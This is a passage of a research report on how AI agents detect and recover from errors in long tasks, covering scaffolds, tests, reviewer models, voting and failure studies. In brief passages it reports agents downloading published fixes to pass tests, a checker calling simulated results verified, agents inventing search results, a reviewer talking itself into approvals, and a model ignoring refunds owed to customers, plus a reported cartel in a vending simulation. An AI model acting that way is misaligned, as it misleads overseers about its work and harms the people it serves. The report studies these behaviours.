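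If models correct many errors while they reason, preventing them from writing out their reasoning should shorten their time horizons. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured how long a task models can complete without a *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before answering. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 and similar models were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, while METR's horizons for agents doubled about every seven months over much of that period.

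METR's usual scoring rule gave the later GPT-5.6 Sol an agent horizon of 11.3 hours, more than 200 times as long. But the gap reflects much more than self-correction, because written reasoning also lets a model store intermediate results and use more computation on a problem. In the running-total experiment, models could add far more numbers in one turn when they reasoned first, and writing down each subtotal would help greatly even if a model never corrected one.

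Agents also have tools, error messages and many turns. METR's tasks are mostly software projects, while the shorter horizon comes from benchmark questions. To isolate the effect of self-correction, researchers would have to give one model the same tasks, tools and amount of reasoning, and vary only whether it could revise its earlier steps.

### Testing whether agents change a failing plan

Most of these experiments test object-level correction, such as fixing a wrong answer or a bad step. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closest to testing meta-level correction directly. It gives coding agents tasks with obstacles, some temporary and some that require outside help. For those that require help, it uses a set of rules to identify the step at which the agent has enough evidence that it can't continue alone.

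An agent that stops before that step has given up too early, and one that keeps issuing useless commands afterwards has persisted too long. Researchers can therefore count both kinds of mistake, much as they count failed repairs and spoiled answers in experiments on answers. An agent that always asked for help would never persist too long, but it would abandon many tasks it could have finished. The test covers only the decision to stop or ask for help, so an agent could pass it and still be unable to replace a bad plan with a better one.

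*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) observed agents in ordinary coding tasks and found that their general approach, such as whether they read the code before editing it, stayed much the same regardless of how complex the task was. This suggests limited flexibility, but the study compares different tasks and doesn't show what an agent does when a plan fails partway through.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) tracked errors within agents' runs. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. But after a decisive error, agents carried on in 82% of cases, such as by repeating a failed strategy or trying a series of plausible fixes for the wrong cause. These agents could evidently fix individual errors, but they often failed to question their diagnosis. To measure how often agents abandon wrong and right diagnoses, an experiment would need to plant a wrong diagnosis in some runs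 and a right one in others.

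## Correcting errors from outside the model: tests, votes, notes and restarts

When an agent trusts a wrong diagnosis, something outside the model may have to expose the mistake. A scaffold can run tests, ask a second model for a review, hold votes, or restart the work from notes or a saved state.

### Tests and compilers

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a two-week run from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can execute. A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

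Nobody supervised the agents as they worked, so they relied on tests, which run the program on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He kept the tests' output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the context window. He also added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours on testing. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks on every change, but the problem never went away completely.

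A failed test shows that something is wrong but not necessarily where. Compiling the Linux kernel is a single job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving more files to GCC. This let different agents fix different bugs. The method needs a program that already does the job correctly, which most new projects don't have.

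A program can also pass its tests and still have weaknesses they don't measure. Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, the agents couldn't make the code small enough, so their compiler calls GCC instead. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed, but thinks design becomes more important when AI automates coding.

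An agent can pass a test without doing the work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked agents to fix known bugs from public software projects. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer can check qualities that are hard to test automatically. It receives the work and a list of requirements, and returns a verdict with a list of faults. Anthropic describes a scaffold for building apps in which one agent expands a short request into a specification, a second writes the code, and a third operates the finished app in a browser as a user would. The second and third agents agree beforehand on what counts as done, which for one part of a video game editor meant 27 criteria. If any of the main grades falls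 below a threshold, the work goes back to the second agent.

Working alone, Claude Opus 4.5 built a game editor whose games didn't respond to the controls. A three-agent setup produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This was a single comparison, and the three agents also worked from a far more detailed specification, so it doesn't show how much the reviewing agent contributed.

At first, the reviewer found real faults but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. An engineer had to read its verdicts, find the ones that seemed wrong, and rewrite its instructions over several rounds, so its standards came partly from a person. Anthropic found adjusting the reviewer much easier than making the coding agent critical of its own work.

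A reviewer that uses the same model as the agents it checks has the same limitations. When Claude agents built a music program, the Claude reviewer noticed that the record button captured no sound, but couldn't judge the music because it can't hear.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If they miss errors independently, two reviewers both miss only 4%. But if the model can never recognize half of the errors each reviewer misses, both miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 10%.

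Agents sometimes fail to act on evidence of an error. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs. The estimate relies on a language model's judgment, and nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer to test it.

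In 34 runs, agents noticed signs of trouble and responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

### A million moves without an error

With voting, the scaffold asks the same question several times and accepts the answer that wins, so it needs no test or reviewer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks,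 but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues, makes separate calls to the model for each move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. Calls leave out the rest of the history, so errors can't come from a long context, but a single wrong position would spoil all the moves after it.

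MAKER therefore keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other, and then:

probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a right answer is 99 times as likely as a wrong one, and each additional vote in the winning answer's lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

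| Required lead (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 107 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

This is why the required lead grows so slowly. A task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead to be equally safe. For a task of s steps and a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient lead is the following number, rounded up:

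k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, this gives a lead of 3.7 votes, which rounds up to four. A four-vote lead takes just over four calls per move on average, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

The low cost depends on voting on single moves. The scaffold counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and long answers are rarely entirely correct. Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that, at 99% accuracy, asking for 1,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one.

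MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks the model again. About 10% of answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around 0.1% of shorter ones. With these rules and a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, made every move correctly.

### What voting requires

Voting removes errors only if the samples don't share them. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on one particular move 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%. If voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and with a required lead of ten it wins 2% of the time. Taking more votes makes the result worse in this case, and one such move is enough to ruin the whole solution.

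Meyerson and colleagues found signs that votes on the same move shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong considerably more often when the system did not strictly discard long and malformed answers. Discarding those answers helped mainly by making these double errors less common, because there were too few such answers to affect the average error rate much. One move still took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Rewording the question for each sample might make errors less alike, but MAKER didn't need this.

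The method also requires a known way to split the task into small steps. In this experiment, people supplied both the steps and the strategy, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle because they could check every move. Nobody can list the steps of debugging a complex system in advance. Votes on code are also hard to count, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

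Meyerson and colleagues have tried a version in which models also propose ways to split a problem and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But MAKER's success with Towers of Hanoi is evidence only about object-level correction, because the models voted on individual steps and would have carried out a wrong strategy without correcting it.

### Notes, saved states and fresh contexts

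Open-ended projects can be too long for one context window, so agents need a way to pass on what they have learned. AI Engineer (2026) describes a method that Anthropic published in November 2025. The first agent takes a request, such as building a browser, and creates a list of features, a progress file and a Git repository, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The list records whether each feature passes its tests. Agents in later sessions can then see what is finished and what to do next.

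Carlini's agents also started every session with no memory of the last one. He told them to update progress files frequently, and agents that were stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which kept two agents from doing the same work.

Notes can preserve mistakes too. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents kept and reused wrong information. About a quarter of the runs went wrong when an agent made something up, such as a search result it never saw. A rule against storing claims without a source might have stopped many of these errors, but it wouldn't catch a misreading of a real source.

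A saved state is a copy of the work, or a log from which the scaffold can reconstruct it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores the log of a session separately from the software that runs the agent. If that software crashes, a new instance reads the log and continues from the last event. The agent can also use the log to look up messages that a summary left out and that might otherwise be lost for good.

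Restoring a saved state works well after a crash or a bad edit. It doesn't help an agent that would follow the same wrong plan again, which was the more common problem in the failed runs. It also can't undo effects outside the saved state. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

A context reset discards the conversation and starts a new agent with a written handover. This removes earlier errors that might cause new ones, but the new agent has only the information in the handover. Anthropic used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when, by its own estimate, its context window was nearly full, and summarizing the conversation wasn't enough to stop this. Anthropic called the resets "dead weight" once Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem.

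Other parts of the app-building scaffold also became less useful with Opus 4.6. The scaffold's engineer stopped dividing the work into short stages and had the reviewer check the app only after the coding agent finished building it. The coding agent stayed on task for more than two hours. Anthropic concludes that a reviewer is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone.

### The same model in different scaffolds

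Developers usually change several things at once, so their accounts can't show how much a scaffold contributes. A fairer test keeps the model and the tasks fixed and changes only the scaffold.

METR (2026) compared time horizons measured with its own general-purpose scaffolds to those measured with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold, a plain loop of actions and results, in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

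Claude Code includes to-do lists for long tasks, but these didn't always help. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may tend to avoid unchecking items it has checked off. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two commercial scaffolds were rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests allow no human input.

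Liu and Han added a control by running the same model in the same scaffold again. They compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. For four of their seven models, the table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks the model solved in each run. People had estimated that each task would take an engineer more than an hour.

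| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 36 and 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20 and 21 | 27 and 27 | 23 and 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 20 | 18 and 18 | 19 and 22 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13 and 15 | 11 and 11 | 10 and 11 |

Across all seven models, changing the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. The median was also 13% when the same scaffold was run again, and 26% when the model was changed. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average over four models.

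The choice of scaffold did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't let a model continue a reply that reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended at that limit failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

Two other comparisons also found that scaffolds affect cost more than success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences in success of at most eight points on 50 tasks, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Agents in Goose tended to fail by stopping when they were stuck,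 while those in OpenHands more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or ran out of turns.

Scaffolds matter more when they compensate for a severe limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to a 20,480-token context window. With a scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43.

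Leaderboards show large differences even without such a limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026) found differences of 20 points or more on Terminal-Bench between scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.6. These gaps may partly reflect how well each scaffold was set up. Liu and Han cite a case in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Competent scaffolds mostly give similar results, but a bad one can evidently make a good model score much lower.

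### Whether harnesses explain the longer horizons

After METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from scaling up models.

The comparisons contradict the claim about harnesses. Claude Code did not give Opus 4.5 a clearly longer horizon than a plain loop did, as it should have if elaborate scaffolds were responsible for much of the growth. METR's result covers only two models, both older than Mythos Preview. But Liu and Han later found the same pattern with Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks with a single command-line tool.

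Carlini also saw large differences between models when he tried the compiler project with every generation of Claude 4. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. This is weaker evidence, because he also improved the tests as he went along.

There is less evidence about code interpreters, but it also counts against Marcus's explanation. Claude Opus 5 normally solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, and its result changed by no more than one task when Liu and Han removed the shell, the tool that runs commands. This test covered one strong model and one set of tasks, so weaker models or longer projects may depend more on running code. But GPT-4 Turbo could already run commands in METR's original study, so access to these tools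 alone can't explain the growth since then.

Marcus may be right about verification if the term includes checks during training. Any improvement from reinforcement learning with such checks stays in the model when someone changes the scaffold, so scaffold comparisons can't measure it or separate it from the effect of making models larger.

They also provide little evidence about the longest projects. Most of METR's tasks at the time took people no more than eight hours, and only three of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. Nobody has run a controlled comparison on anything like the two-week compiler project, which no agent could have finished in one session. Such a project needs some scaffold, though not necessarily an elaborate one, since the loop that kept Carlini's agents going was only a few lines long.

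## What the records of long runs show about recovery

Scaffold comparisons count how many tasks an agent solves, but researchers have to read the records of its runs step by step to see what it does when its plan fails.

### METR's 63 failed runs

Kwa and colleagues listed the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main drivers of longer horizons. Their only counts came from 63 failed runs, 31 from GPT-4 1106 (a 2023 model) and 32 from o1, and they gave each run one label.

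| Reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Bad plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The sample is small, but the drop from 12 to 2 is probably not luck. If both models had been equally likely to repeat failed actions, a gap this large would appear about once in 400 such comparisons.

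Better self-correction is only one possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues point out that o1's failures came from harder tasks, since it solved more of the easier ones. The two models also ran in different scaffolds, and the one o1 used, Triframe, may have blocked some repeated commands from running.

The other labels don't suggest much progress in meta-level correction. Bad plans were at least as common among o1's failures, and giving up early was twice as common. That last label includes submitting an answer without checking it for mistakes.

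Contractors also read runs from groups of tasks on which newer models did much better. They saw models from GPT-4o onwards recover from errors that earlier models had got stuck on. But agents still tended to assume that they knew how to do a task, and reconsidered only after failing. In one security task, the agent had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. When one encoding failed, even the best models tried another, and none ran the standard command that identifies the encoding.

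Agents still repeat themselves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which reviews 27 papers, describes agents that reread the same files and repeat failed calls as their runs get longer.

### Where errors enter and when they become visible

*Failure as a Process* covers far more runs than METR's comparison. It tracks 1,184 failed coding runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, the run became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

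In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got an error message only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never recovered after that point. A better agent could presumably have moved the finished files into the right folder at step 23.

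In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, but ignored, forgot or misread it. It lacked the necessary knowledge or skill in 33%. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an unchecked assumption.

Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs but in only 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that responding to a sign matters more than receiving one. However, the count for failed runs stops when the run becomes unrecoverable, often within a step or two of the decisive error, so agents in those runs had less time to respond.

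In 24% of failed runs, the agent tried to recover but spent most of its remaining steps repairing something that wasn't the cause of the failure. These attempts lasted a median of 21 steps and made up 39% of all steps taken after the run was lost.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents worked mostly on research questions. The original error was a bad decision despite adequate information in 42% of runs and an invented fact or result in 26%. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had seen. Misread information took the longest to produce a visible failure, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with five for inventions.

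Agents rarely acted on evidence against the error. In 41 of the 68 runs that contained such evidence, an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the error first appeared.

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, and in each one they traced the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. An error that an agent had completely repaired could hardly qualify, so their finding that no response fully removed the error is weaker evidence about agents' ability to recover than it seems. The more informative result is that new plans typically kept the old false belief, so the agents were monitoring their progress without correcting their diagnosis.

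### Which checks could have caught the errors

Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have both observed each error and reached the information it had corrupted. Several safeguards could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Runs in which it could have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 74% | 11 |
| Task and its limits fixed in writing at the start | 67% | 17 |
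| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

Tests rank low partly because most of these tasks involved answering questions rather than writing programs. An agent answering a question can't rely on an error message, so it has to look for evidence that it is wrong.

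In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a system that other people used, so almost none of the runs could do lasting damage outside the agents' own workspace. Wang, Wen and colleagues took their example of an error that does such damage from a different collection. In that example, the 98-action Alex Turner run, the agent renamed its own account and sent its question to the wrong colleague.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone either action. Someone could change the account name back, but the message could not be unsent. The agent could still have recovered the task by writing to the real Alex at any time while it waited. Evidence of the problem appeared twice in the record, but the agent did not respond to it either time.

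### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

For HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on tasks of increasing length and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories.

| Category | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in a bowl of a different color, the agent picks a matching one |
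| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table records when each entry was created |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
| History error accumulation | Earlier mistakes carry over into later steps and compound |
| Memory limitation | The agent's memory or context can't hold what the task requires |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent loses a requirement that it was given earlier |

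As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. This is partly to be expected, because longer tasks gave the agents more to plan and remember. The categories also don't separate failures the agent noticed from those it didn't, so a forgotten requirement counts the same whether the agent remembered it too late or never did.

Agents' performance also often deteriorates over time in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's simulation of a vending business. Every model they tested had some runs that went off course, for instance after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Each decision is easy on its own, so these failures suggest that the agents had trouble keeping track of the business and recovering from a wrong belief about it.

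Newer models earn much more. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now runs a harder version with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In this version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500, and its score is its final balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,182, a figure also reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

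These balances are weak evidence of better recovery. A model can earn more by misreading fewer deliveries, noticing its misreadings sooner, or negotiating harder. GPT-5.1 lost money when it paid a supplier that had gone out of business, and better checking beforehand would have prevented the loss. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds, which presumably raised its balance without making it more coherent. The researchers also acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation.

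### How often agents recover

Published recovery rates differ widely, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What counts as recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The agent solves the task despite a mistake | 30.5% of runs with a mistake |
| *When to Intervene?* | The agent removes one particular error | 55% of errors on desktop tasks, 33% on web tasks |
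| *Failure as a Process* | A successful run contains at least one repaired error | 71% of successful runs |

An agent can remove an error and still fail for another reason, so the first rate is lower than the second on comparable tasks. The last figure leaves out failed runs.

*When to Intervene?* also allows a rough comparison of how much improvement comes from making fewer errors and how much from recovering better. It covers three models on desktop tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets. The rates per run below are calculated from its counts of runs, errors and recoveries.

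| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.5 left a third as many errors unrepaired as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. It would have left 0.55 per run if only the number of errors had fallen, and 0.66 if only the repair rate had risen, to 66%. Both changes therefore mattered, and the drop in errors mattered slightly more than the higher repair rate.

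The division is only approximate. One error often leads to others, so a model that repairs its mistakes quickly may also make fewer of them. The older model might also have made errors that were harder to repair. Differences between tasks don't seem to explain the gap in recovery, because it was just as large on tasks where all three models made errors. The models are from 2025 and early 2026, and nobody in this study timed people on the same tasks, so the figures can't be converted into time horizons.

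When agents showed that they had recognized an error, they typically did so about one step after making it. Of the errors they recovered from on desktop tasks, they repaired 73% within two steps of recognizing them. Some repairs took much longer, up to 78 steps after the error on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. A scaffold that stepped in at every error would interrupt many repairs that the agent was about to make, while one that always waited would waste many steps.

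Feedback seems to affect recovery more than whether an agent notices its mistake. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks. Agents doing other work in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to tests and error messages, which can expose a bug that the agent's reasoning misses and confirm that a repair worked. Some of the gap may instead exist because the terminal tasks were harder. Across all tasks, agents caught their first mistake without any visible sign of trouble in only about one run in seven.

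### How reliable the labels are

Two people who read the same run can disagree about what went wrong. Researchers measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two readers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For HORIZON's categories, kappa was 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and the model judge, but the check covered only 40 runs. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake was.

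Agreement in *Failure as a Process* was higher, at 0.78 to 0.94. However, two people independently checked labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had already drafted, and starting from the same draft probably made them more likely to agree.

Model judges are much less reliable at finding the exact step where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best found the first mistake in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of terminal runs, and the judges did worse as runs got longer. When two models sorted mistakes into 88 detailed categories, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.30), although they agreed much better on the ten broad families.

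This concern applies especially to the study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, who used Claude to label every run and had no people repeat the labelling. Among the runs where people had marked the decisive step, Claude placed the error's entry within one step of it 59% of the time.

Human labelers can miss the cause too. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the data, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the original labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator, usually the one that browsed the web.

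Even perfect labels wouldn't show that a recovery caused a success. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired all their errors, 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none. Easier tasks probably produce fewer errors, and those errors are probably simpler to fix, which would raise the 60% figure even if the repairs made no difference. A run also needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so that group probably contains harder tasks.

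A similar problem affects the claim that agents learn from their recoveries. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but 48% of later errors of other types. They may have reused what they learned, but the types of error an agent has already repaired are also more likely to be easy ones, which it would often repair again without any learning.

### Planting the same error in matched runs

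An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing when an error occurs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, came close to such an experiment. He gave six models 24 tasks that required several tool calls, such as booking travel or managing files, and made one tool misbehave once at a chosen point. Some runs got an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Others got a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. Matched runs had no planted fault.

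Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of runs with an explicit error but in only 59% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of runs without a planted fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms or reactions to something else. Instructing agents to check each result made no difference to detection.

Kraishan scored recovery separately, by checking whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as the same model's run without one. Two fault-free runs of a task matched only 63% of the time, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of recovery. Of the four kinds of fault, only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 40%. Models with extended reasoning noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without it and changed their next action more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often.

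The experiment tests reactions to faulty tools more than self-correction, because the planted errors weren't the agents' own. The wrong values didn't change the underlying files and accounts, so an agent could finish correctly without detecting them. The tasks were also short, with a limit of 15 tool calls.

A test of METR's claim would need longer tasks and errors in the agent's own work. Researchers could save a run partway through a programming task and make three copies, leaving one unchanged and planting the same bug in the other two. In one of those two, software would put the bug back whenever the agent removed it. Suppose agents then succeeded in 60% of unchanged runs, 45% of runs where they could remove the bug, and 15% of runs where it kept returning. Without repairs, the bug would lower the success rate by 45 percentage points, and repairs would recover 30 of those points, or two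 thirds. The real share would probably be somewhat lower, since a bug that keeps returning also confuses the agent and uses up its steps.

The researchers would need about 95 runs in each group to reliably detect a drop in success from 60% to 40%. They should also include bugs that models introduced in their own work, because models may find artificial bugs easier or harder to notice. To test meta-level correction, they could plant a wrong diagnosis in the agent's notes instead of a bug in its code, and compare the results with runs where the notes contain the right diagnosis.

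Running an old and a new model on the same tasks, in the same scaffold and with the same planted errors, would show whether the new one recovers better. If the new model regained a larger share of the success lost to those errors, that would directly support METR's explanation. If both regained the same share but the new model succeeded more often in runs without planted errors, its advantage would have to come from something other than repairing errors of that kind.

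## How agents do on long tasks in real work

An agent's everyday work contains no deliberately planted errors, but a person can step in when a run goes wrong. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents complete tasks employees give them. OpenAI's success rates are rising quickly, but both companies' agents do far worse than you would expect from their benchmark results.

### How OpenAI scores its agents' work

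METR chooses its tasks, times people on them and gives every agent the same set. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI instead analyzed the requests that members of its research organization had sent to coding agents since January. An AI "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need.

The September figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, agents succeeded in 46% of the tasks with a clear outcome, and a fifth of all tasks had an unclear one, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Workplace data can therefore overrepresent work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do.

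The method shows what employees get from agents on the work they choose to give them. It can't isolate improvement in the models, because the requests change from month to month. OpenAI also updated the method for its November report, so the figures in the two reports shouldn't be read as one continuous series.

### The rise from March to October

The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

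| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The other 54% of the shorter tasks in October include some that agents completed with help, as well as those that failed.

We can roughly estimate time horizons from these rates by letting 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two bands and drawing a logistic curve through each month's figures. The 50% horizon is then about 51 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. On this estimate, the workplace horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than the doubling every 3.6 months that METR reported for its own tasks in November.

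The 80% horizon rises much less in this calculation, from 13 minutes to 16, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. But both October success rates are far below 80%, so the 80% horizon is a long extrapolation. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, it would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction, while the 35% counts only tasks that agents completed alone. Researchers' everyday requests also aren't always well defined.

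### Success by kind of work

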